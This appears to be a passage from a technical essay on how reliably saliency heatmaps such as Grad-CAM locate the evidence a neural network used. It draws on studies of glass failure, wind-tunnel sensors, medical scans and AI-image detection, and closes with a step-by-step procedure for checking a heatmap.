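In *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses* (2022), Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps of different resolutions with known physical features. They simulated thin sheets of glass, each with 3,456 atoms in a square about 8.5 nanometres wide, and drew each sheet as a 128 by 128 image. The silicon atoms form rings, and any ring without six sides counts as a defect. They trained one ResNet-50 to predict how disordered a sheet was and another to predict how far it would stretch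 before the first bond broke.

The maps came from four depths of the network and ranged from 32 by 32 cells to 4 by 4. Each cell is 2.7 ångströms wide in the finest map, less than two bond lengths, and 21 ångströms wide in the coarsest. For the disorder network, Font-Clos and colleagues correlated each map, pixel by pixel, with a picture of the defects. The 32 by 32 maps matched the defects best, and the match was weaker in more disordered sheets.

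A finer map has an advantage in this comparison whether or not it is faithful, because cells of 21 ångströms are too large to outline a single ring. The finest map also comes from an early layer, where features describe local shapes and Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients tends to introduce the most error. A channel that responds to irregular rings would match the defects even if it had little effect on the prediction. The correlation shows that the map follows a real structure, but it is weaker evidence that the prediction depended on that structure.

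The 4 by 4 maps were useful for finding where a sheet would break. In sheets that broke early, the peak of the stretching network's map was close to the first broken bond, even though the training data contained no break locations. In sheets that broke late, the peak was further off and the map was more spread out. The team measured the spread with the participation ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{\big(\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2\big)^2}{N^2 \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^4}$$

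where $G_{ij}$ is the map's value at a pixel and $N^2$ the number of pixels. A uniform map has a ratio of 1, and a map with equal values on a quarter of the pixels and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of 1/4. An enlarged 4 by 4 map can't go below 1/16, however small the weak spot in the glass.

The team adapted Grad-CAM to the data in two ways. They replaced the ReLU with the absolute value because the network predicts a number instead of a class, so evidence for a lower value matters as much as evidence for a higher one. They also averaged the heatmaps over 64 shifted and flipped copies of each image. The simulated sheets wrap around at the edges, so a circular shift gives another valid picture of the same sheet, without the seam it would create in a photo.

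The model could also locate breaks without a saliency map. It predicted the breaking point at each position of a window slid along sheets four times as long as the training sheets. The quarter of the sheet with the lowest predictions contained the actual break nearly 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

### Pressure sensors: the cause can lie outside the grid

Computing scores at the input avoids the network's coarse grid. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026) did this for 37 working pressure sensors around the profile of a wing section. They mounted the section on a flexible beam in a wind tunnel and sawed into the beam near its support, up to half its width. They trained a network to distinguish between an intact beam, four lengths of cut and an added weight, using 1.5 seconds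 of pressure readings. Its accuracy averaged 91.6 percent with the section level. A second network, for a section tilted by 8 degrees, reached 89.2 percent.

Franz and colleagues used integrated gradients and summed each sensor's scores over time. The sensors at the front edge of the profile scored highest, especially numbers 14 to 16. The damage was in the beam, which had no pressure sensors, so no heatmap of these inputs could have marked it. A cut lets the beam sag and twist further, which changes how the air meets the wing, and the network presumably detected this change at the front edge. Someone who assumed the damage was at the highest-scoring sensors would inspect the wrong part.

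The scores depend on the baseline, and the team used three: zero pressure everywhere, each sensor's fluctuations without its average, and each sensor's average without its fluctuations. They then fed these reduced inputs to the original networks and also trained new networks on them:

| Input | Original networks, level / tilted (% correct) | Newly trained networks, level / tilted (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
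| Averages only | 50.4 / 62.0 | 86.5 / 83.7 |
| Fluctuations only | 16.7 / 16.7 | 47.4 / 34.8 |
| Zero pressure | 16.7 / 16.7 | – |

Guessing among six conditions gives 16.7 percent accuracy. The 37 averages therefore contained most of the information. With the averages as the baseline, the scores were small and scattered. This doesn't mean the sensors were unimportant, because the baseline already contained much of what the networks needed, which left less for the scores to explain.

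Neighbouring sensors sometimes had scores with opposite signs. In one recording, sensor 14 had mostly negative scores and sensors 15 and 16 had mostly positive ones. The total score for a single sensor ranged from about −2 to 2, although the output is a probability and all scores together can add up to at most 1. Franz and colleagues have no physical explanation for the large negative scores. The network may be computing differences between neighbouring sensors. If an output is 10 times the difference between readings of 1.05 and 1.00, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the two sensors scores of 10.5 and −10. Their total of 0.5 is informative, but neither score means much alone.

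### Equally good models, different sensors

Correlated sensors also allow models to make the same predictions in different ways. Suppose two neighbouring sensors always have the same reading $r$, and the correct output is $2r$. All of these models are perfect on such data:

| Model | Credit for sensor 1 | Credit for sensor 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2r_1$ | $2r$ | 0 | $2r$ |
| $r_1 + r_2$ | $r$ | $r$ | $2r$ |
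| $12r_1 - 10r_2$ | $12r$ | $-10r$ | $2r$ |

Each row describes its model correctly. The mistake would be to conclude from the first model that only the place under sensor 1 matters.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured this effect with artificial data for which the right answer is known. They generated maps of sea temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations from real records. The output to predict was a sum with one term per cell,

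$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{460} C_i(x_i)$$

where each $C_i$ is a randomly generated function made of straight pieces. The true contribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. To strengthen the correlations, the team repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, in which all cells rise and fall together. They trained ten networks, differing only in their random starting weights, for each of nine levels of correlation and four sizes of training set, 360 in all.

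With 1,000 training examples, the average match between the heatmaps and the true contributions improved at first as correlation increased, and didn't get worse after that. But individual maps varied more in how well they matched the truth, and this variation rose sharply from the sixth correlation level on, with some maps close to the truth and others far from it. With a million examples, which few real sensor datasets have, the networks learned nearly the right function, and their maps matched the truth at every level.

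A poor match could mean that the saliency method had misrepresented the network or that the network had learned something else. To find out which, Krell and colleagues changed the inputs and checked whether the output responded as expected from the maps. The maps did about equally well on these tests at all levels of correlation, so the team concluded that the networks themselves differed.

Maps that agreed with those of the other networks also tended to be closer to the truth. When the true map is unknown, one can therefore train several networks from different starting weights and compare their maps. If the maps disagree, each may still accurately describe its own network, but none reliably describes the physical system. Agreement may not indicate accuracy in other settings, since the experiment used fully connected networks and a function in which cells don't interact.

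### What grouping cells changes

Grouping cells removes much of the disagreement. In the example with two sensors, the pair's total is $2r$ in all three models. Krell and colleagues tested square blocks from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 cells with SHAP, a method that estimates each input's average effect over many combinations of present and missing inputs. The results matched the truth substantially better at 2 by 2, which suggests that the networks differed mostly in how credit was divided among close neighbours.

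Adding up the scores of single cells worked almost exactly as well as running SHAP on whole blocks. That probably won't hold for every network. If a network's output is the larger of two readings and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Krell and colleagues cite an earlier study of a fog-forecasting network in which explanations at different scales could describe the model's behaviour in completely opposite ways. A result that changes with block size may reflect such interactions between readings, so results for more than one size are worth reporting.

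Square blocks also miss correlations between distant places, such as two ocean regions whose temperatures rise and fall together. Grouping sensors by correlation instead of distance would catch these, but someone has to choose the minimum correlation. Grouping makes the result more stable but reduces resolution. On the electrode grid, a 2 by 2 block covers 20 by 20 mm, which halves the resolution in each direction.

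### Importance in cells outside the body

Deb, Sharma and Salekin (2026), in *Representation Is Not Enough*, trained a model to recognise stress from thermal video. Software set everything outside the person's body to zero and divided each frame into a 6 by 8 grid of cells. They measured each cell's importance with a grouped form of SHAP, removing the cell's entire sequence of 25 frames in many combinations with other cells.

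For one participant, Deb and colleagues compared two clips from the same stressful task. The model gave the first a 93.5 percent probability of stress and the second only 15.9 percent. In the second clip, the two strongest effects came from cells at the right edge of the grid, which Deb and colleagues describe as background-adjacent. These two cells lowered the raw score by 1.63 and 0.73, while the strongest cell in favour of stress raised it by 0.69.

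A cell that stays outside the body contains only zeros, so its importance can't come from the temperature of the wall. The model may have responded to the outline of the body or to the pattern of empty cells. The method compares each cell with that participant's average features, not with an empty image, so an empty cell isn't neutral. A person also moves during the 25 frames, and a cell that looks empty in one frame may contain an arm in another, so calling a cell empty requires checking the whole clip.

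Another participant's misclassified clip doesn't fit this pattern, because the cell with the strongest effect was on or near the lower torso. Across 14 participants, removing the five most important cells changed the score by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.15 for five random cells. The importance scores therefore identified cells that influenced the model, but a cell's influence isn't necessarily a sign of stress in the body.

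### Enough sensors to predict, too few to locate

A model can predict accurately from sensors that are too sparse to show what caused the prediction. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 people performing eight gestures, such as tapping and stroking, on a virtual robot, then simulated a touch-sensitive skin for the robot's arm at 50 resolutions. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 8 sensors per 24 cm and levelled off at about 18 sensors.

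At 18 sensors per 24 cm, sensors are 1.3 cm apart, so two fingertips show up as separate contacts only if the sensors they activate are at least 2.7 cm apart. A classifier may not need to separate them, because a tap and a stroke also differ in duration and movement. One of the two classifiers received only summary features, such as the size of the contact area and the path of its centre. Crowder and colleagues tested gesture recognition, not saliency maps, so their sensor density is a guide for predicting gestures but not for locating the touch that determined the prediction.

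Adding sensors helps with location but makes neighbouring sensors' readings more alike. As a result, the heatmap may show the important area more sharply while dividing credit among individual sensors more arbitrarily. It is therefore better to give locations in millimetres than by sensor number, and to keep groups of sensors the same physical size when comparing arrays of different density.

### Removing sensors one at a time or in groups

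With few inputs, one can remove each sensor in turn and record how the output changes. For the 64 electrodes this takes 64 runs of the network, and testing all 2,016 pairs is still feasible. Removal is a better choice than an enlarged class activation map when the network's cells are wider than the sensor spacing, or when the goal is to learn what happens if a sensor fails. Removing sensors in groups is better when neighbours measure much the same thing or when a whole patch might come loose.

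Correlation between electrodes also weakens this method. If a network averages 16 electrodes with similar readings, removing one changes the average by at most a sixteenth of that electrode's reading, so all 16 look unimportant. Removing them together shows their joint effect.

The measured effect of replacing a sensor's reading also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a model computes $2x_1$, and two standardised sensors with a correlation of 0.9 both read 1. Setting $x_1$ to its average of 0 changes the output by 2. Setting it to 0.9, the best linear estimate from its neighbour, changes the output by 0.2. The larger change measures how strongly the model uses the sensor, and the smaller one measures how much the sensor adds to what its neighbour already provides.

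Replacing a reading with the average can also create an input that would never occur. With a correlation of 0.99 and normally distributed readings, a sensor that reads 0 while its neighbour reads 1 is about seven standard deviations from the value expected given that neighbour. The network has probably never received anything like it, so part of the change in output may be due to the unusual input. Estimating the reading from neighbours avoids this problem, but then a sensor that the model relies on heavily can appear to have no effect.

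Retraining without the sensor also avoids strange inputs, but it produces a different model. If two sensors are identical and the original network uses only the first, removing that sensor ruins the network's predictions, while a network retrained without it predicts just as well. An engineer deciding which sensors to buy needs the result from retraining. Someone investigating why the existing network made a decision needs to remove sensors from that network, preferably in groups and with more than one replacement value.

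## How to check a heatmap before relying on it

A red patch over the lower left lung on a chest X-ray invites several conclusions. A radiologist might take it to mean that the model used that part of the picture, that it used the shadow there, that one particular pixel tipped the score, or that the patient has a disease in that spot. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
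|---|---|
| The model used this region | Changing the region alters the score more than changing other regions of the same size |
| The model used this object | The score changes when the object goes and the background stays, and changes little when only the background goes |
| The model used this pixel | The pixel has an effect that its neighbours don't share, and the map still marks it after ordinary noise |
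| The cause in the world is here | Evidence from outside the model, such as a known physical mechanism or an experiment |

A correct map may still not support the last claim. In the wind tunnel experiment with the sawn beam, the damaged part had no pressure sensors, so no map could have marked the damage.

### Heatmaps as evidence against a photo

An online marketplace that rejects a review photo as AI-generated may have to justify the decision on appeal. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heatmap could serve as evidence in such cases. Their detector is a small trained classifier on top of a frozen vision transformer. They computed heatmaps with 15 methods and added three trivial controls that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob in the middle of the image, and the image's own edges.

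The maps faced two tests. In the first, the team blurred patches of the photo in the order of the map's ranking and recorded the average drop in the detector's score. A map passed if the drop was larger than for the random map, with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above zero. The second test was the pointing game on 200 photos in which an AI tool had altered one area. Here are the results for some of the maps:

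| Map | Extra drop over random, 200 edited photos | Extra drop over random, 60 fully generated photos | Peak inside the edited area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | 80.0 (5 photos) |
| Blurring one patch at a time | 0.176 | 0.113 | 60.5 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 42.0 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 17.0 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 8.0 |
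| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 20.5 |
| Control: edges | 0.015 | −0.037 | 65.0 |
| Control: central blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 56.0 |
| Control: random | – | – | 7.5 |

Attention rollout multiplies the transformer's attention weights across its layers to trace how much each patch contributes to the output. The region ensemble, the team's own method, scores irregular regions that follow object borders. The first five maps in the table passed the blurring test on both edited and generated photos, and the three Grad-CAM variants passed on neither. Of the 17 maps that the team compared with the random map, 12 passed on edited photos and 8 on generated ones.

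The pointing game gave different results. None of the methods that produced a map for every photo matched the edge map. RISE scored 80 percent, but it found positive evidence in only five of the edited photos, so that score means little. The edits tend to be near the centre, so a map can find them without depending on the detector at all. A central blob gets 56 percent, which makes a hit rate of 60 percent less impressive than it sounds. On an earlier version of the detector, the blob hit the edited area in 68 percent of 100 photos, and the best real method did so in 53 percent.

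Large edits explain much of the blob's success. A separate comparison on the earlier detector measured overlap with the edited area, and the region ensemble beat the blob on small edits but lost to it on large ones. The edited area is also an imprecise target, because for one of the editing tools, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside the region it was told to change.

The ranking of methods also depended on the detector. The earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photos as real, and no map beat the random one on those photos, where there was hardly any positive evidence to locate. Kuturin and colleagues stress that a map that beats the controls is not necessarily a faithful explanation, because it has passed only one test with one way of removing patches.

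### A steady map can ignore the picture

Kuturin and colleagues also measured how much maps for 184 images change when slight random noise (standard deviation 0.03) is added to the input. Their version of maximum sensitivity is one minus the rank correlation between the old and new maps, for the worse of two noisy copies. A value of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means no relation. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored between 0.91 and 1.09, so the noise reordered their maps almost completely. The controls scored 0.00 because they don't respond to what the detector does, and a fixed pattern of random noise would be just as stable.

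Rank correlation gives all patches equal weight, so a score near 1 doesn't prove that the brightest area moved across the photo. It does mean that we can't draw conclusions from the order of individual patches.

Attention rollout uses only the fixed transformer, not the classifier trained on top of it, so it would produce the same map for a cat detector built on the same transformer. Its maps still hardly changed when the team compressed ten photos, with a rank correlation above 0.99. It also came third in the blurring test, presumably because patches that carry a lot of information in the transformer matter to most classifiers that use it. Neither result shows that the map describes this detector's decision.

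The team's other measure, infidelity, checks how well a map predicts the effect of removing random parts of the picture:

$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{P}\Big(\beta\sum_{p\in P}M_p-\big[S(x)-S(x_{-P})\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $P$ is a random fifth of the patches, $x_{-P}$ the picture without them, $n$ the number of such random sets, and $\beta$ a factor that puts the map on the scale of the score. Lower results are better. Integrated gradients got 3.31, Grad-CAM 2.14, Grad-CAM++ 1.22, and the controls about 1.1 to 1.2. The controls may have had an advantage, because a map with positive values everywhere predicts a similar drop for every random fifth of the photo, which is a reasonable prediction if the signs of AI generation are spread over the whole frame.

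### Scrambling the network's weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they progressively randomised the network's weights from the last layer to the first, comparing the map at each step with the original. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

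Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients fell in between, since the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map.

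Whether a method passes depends on how one compares the maps. By structural similarity, a measure of local visual resemblance, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may also make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map could change because of the added noise.

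Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test pictures were too simple. A handwritten digit is alone in its picture, so an untrained network's map may well highlight it too, and would then look like the trained network's map whatever the method. They built a harder task by placing two photos together, for example an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because it marked only the espresso on the trained network but both photos on an untrained one.

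Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, raise a more basic problem, which is that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. Structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero too, which counts as a strong reaction to the random weights. This favours noisy methods such as pixel gradients. In a test that covered parts of the picture, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat pixel gradients, the reverse of their order in the sanity check.

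Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when a model's later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank in either case. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals around each block of layers, so randomizing one layer may hardly change the output.

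The randomisation check doesn't test whether a heatmap marks the right place. If faulty software mirrored every heatmap left to right, the maps from before and after randomisation would be just as similar to each other, so the method would get the same result while marking the wrong side of every picture. The check also misses the error when a map sits half a block off, as ResNet heatmaps can. Low similarity after randomisation shows that the map depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is more than the result supports.

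### Deletion, insertion and the size of a patch

Deletion tests, like the blurring test on the review photos, come closer to the question of location. A common summary of the drops in the score is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[S(x)-S(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals. If three patches contribute 4, 2 and 1 to the score, removing them in that order gives total drops of 4, 6 and 7, an average of 5.7. The reverse order gives 1, 3 and 7, an average of 3.7. Insertion tests instead add the most important parts first to a blank or blurred picture, and a good map should make the score rise quickly.

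A test that removes patches of an image cannot confirm detail finer than those patches. If a network relies on a spot 8 pixels wide and the test removes patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a map that peaks on the spot and a map that peaks 15 pixels away in the same patch get the same result. The test also cannot check the order in which a map ranks patches removed in the same step. In the study of AI-generated photos, the detector divided each image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. The test's first step removed 15 percent of them, or about 86, so a map that ranked the crucial patch first did no better at that step than one that ranked it eightieth.

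Smaller patches have their own problems. Removing a few pixels may change nothing, because nearby pixels carry similar information, and removing hundreds of small patches produces an image unfamiliar to the model. For a coarse Grad-CAM map, small patches would mostly test the interpolation, which determines how pixels within a cell are ranked.

The result can also depend on what replaces the missing patches. When Kuturin and colleagues switched from blurring to filling with the average colour on their earlier detector, one region-based method's score relative to the random map went from −0.76 to +2.36. Neither score differed reliably from zero, and with the average colour the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photos, so a few extreme photos produced the large average. This is weak evidence about which method is better but a good reason to try at least two replacements. Blurring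 also favours maps that were made by blurring patches.

### Comparing maps with doctors' markings

Medical researchers have often judged heatmaps by whether they mark what a specialist would mark. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays with marked pneumonia or collapsed lungs. Every method failed at least one test, and networks trained to locate the disease did better. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) found that Grad-CAM generally located diseases better than the other methods tested but worse than radiologists did. The gap with radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a map with large cells.

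Medical researchers still rarely measure the quality of their maps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies that explained models for scans such as MRI and CT. Grad-CAM and related methods appeared in 21 of them, but only four studies measured how good the maps were. The rest mostly relied on visual inspection or comparison with known anatomy.

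Coarse cells are a bigger problem in three dimensions. Bhati and colleagues give the example of a scan with 128 points along each side, 1 mm apart. After the model halves the resolution four times, the map has 8 cells per side, each covering 16 by 16 by 16 mm, or about 4.1 cubic centimetres. A small multiple sclerosis lesion could disappear inside one cell. They also warn that a heatmap's overlap with a lesion doesn't show that the model relied on it.

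Şüyun, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) give a good example of reporting in *Edge-Deployable Lightweight Deep Learning for Hypertensive Retinopathy Grading from En-Face OCT*. They trained two small networks to grade damage from high blood pressure on scans of the retina. Before showing any heatmap, they explain in the methods section that one network's final grid has 7 by 7 cells, that each cell spans a seventh of the view in each direction, and that some of the apparent spread of a map comes from enlarging it. They also state that the maps come from only one of the five networks whose votes make up the system. For the 7 by 7 design, that network was the weakest of the five, with 52 percent accuracy compared with 73 percent for all five together.

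Şüyun and colleagues then show both successes and failures. On a scan with moderate damage, both designs' maps followed the large blood vessels, which are central to the grading criteria. On a scan with severe damage, both maps put little colour on the most conspicuous abnormality, a cyst-like area on the right, and peaked elsewhere. An eye specialist on the team marked such cases on the scans. The team had no outlines of individual lesions, so it calculated no overlap scores and says nobody should use the system to locate lesions.

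The Grad-CAM map may be accurate even though it doesn't highlight the cyst-like area. The networks learned from grades alone, and Şüyun and colleagues point out that texture or vessel width across the whole retina may separate the grades better than any single lesion. If so, the model may not have used the cyst. The grid could also explain why the map misses small findings, since a cell is 10 to 100 times coarser than some of the lesions that doctors look for. Covering the cyst-like area and recomputing the grade would help to show whether the map is wrong or the model doesn't use that area. If the score hardly changed under several different replacements, the model probably didn't depend on it.

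A map for the grade "normal" shows evidence for normality, and a healthy vessel could be such evidence. They therefore seem too harsh in calling any concentrated patch on a healthy retina spurious on the grounds that there is no damage to find. The patches they saw partly followed horizontal bands produced by the scanner, which is a better reason for suspicion.

### Comparing regions across models

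Sometimes the question concerns a model's habits across a whole dataset. A model that detects fluid around the lungs might partly rely on signs of the patient's sex if most of its training examples with fluid came from men. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*, propose a test for this called OSCAR:

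1. Take the model under test and train two others, one for the same task on data balanced by sex and one that predicts sex.
2. Compute a map for every test image and every model, average it over blocks of the image, and rank the blocks.
3. Take each block's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how far the rankings of the tested model and the sex model agree beyond what both share with the balanced model.

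The last step uses a partial correlation. With $r_{ts}$, $r_{tb}$ and $r_{sb}$ for the correlations between the tested, sex and balanced models' rankings, it is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{ts}-r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

For a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays in which sex and disease were almost perfectly linked, the value was 0.90 to 0.92. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data. For networks trained to recognise blond hair in face photos, the values also stayed stable when the team retrained the networks from different starting weights.

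They then checked whether the blocks' locations mattered. Inside the network, they weakened the blocks linked to the shortcut and strengthened those linked to the task. For the ResNet-50 on face photos, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 20.8 to 74.8 percent. When they moved each block's value at least half the map away, accuracy averaged 21.1 percent, about the same as doing nothing, so the improvement depended on where the values were. On chest X-rays the improvement was much smaller, from 25.9 to 30.3 percent, and a second network got slightly worse. Location may help less there because signs of sex could be spread over the whole X-ray and fluid isn't always in the same place.

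OSCAR requires aligned images, such as cropped faces or X-rays taken from the same direction. Its significance test also seems too lenient for Grad-CAM, because it shuffles the blocks as if they were independent. The ResNet-50's maps had 49 cells, and the blocks were smaller than the cells, so interpolation gave neighbouring blocks nearly the same values.

### A procedure for a single heatmap

Suppose a ResNet-50 classifies a chest X-ray that covers an area 35 cm wide, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and the Grad-CAM map is red over the lower left lung. Some of the following checks have been tested, and others are inferences from how the maps work.

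1. Show the 7 by 7 grid as plain squares next to the smooth heatmap, and check that the software has placed it over the part of the picture the network received. Showing the grid is an inference from how enlargement works. The placement check has a record of catching real errors. Kuturin and colleagues' detector sees only a central square of each photo, but their evaluation code at first stretched the maps over the whole photo. Correcting this raised the region ensemble's hit rate from 36 to 53 percent on the earlier detector.

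2. State the cell size in physical units. Here it is 5 cm, so a nodule 1 cm wide covers about a thirtieth of a cell's area. This is arithmetic, and the retinal study and the review of 3D scans both do a version of it. The receptive field belongs in the same sentence, because it is much wider than the cell.

3. Shift the X-ray by 8, 16 and 24 pixels in each direction, compute new maps, shift them back and record how far the peak and the marked area moved. A shift of 32 pixels, one full stride, is a useful reference because the maps should then nearly coincide away from the borders. Researchers have tested this approach on pixel-level maps. Using fractions of the stride for class activation maps is an inference from how striding works. The check can't reveal a constant offset, such as the half-block shift in some ResNets. For that, one needs a network trained to rely on a mark in a known place.

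4. Add realistic noise. Two exposures of the same object are ideal, and otherwise the simulated noise should match what the device produces. Only copies with the same prediction count, and all maps need a common colour scale. Adding noise is standard practice, although many experiments use a convenient noise level instead of a measured one.

5. Compare the map with a central blob, the picture's edges and random noise, using the same score for all of them. This is tested practice. It also makes sense to include the average heatmap of many other X-rays, because a map that looks the same for every patient says little about this one. That addition is an inference.

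6. Remove the marked region with at least two kinds of replacement, and compare the effect with that of removing a region of the same shape elsewhere. Removal is tested practice, and Achara and colleagues' shuffled blocks are a tested version of the comparison over long distances. One could also move the region by one cell, then two, and note the distance at which the effect clearly weakens. This last idea is untested, but it measures location directly. If several places carry the same evidence, as with correlated sensors, they have to go together.

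7. Report a region no smaller than the cell, the movement found in steps 3 and 4, or the distance found in step 6, whichever is largest. This rule is an inference too. If the peak moved by 3 cm under shifts and noise, and the removal test could only distinguish places 8 cm apart, the report can say that the model relied on an area about 8 cm wide in the lower left lung. It can't say that the model found the nodule.
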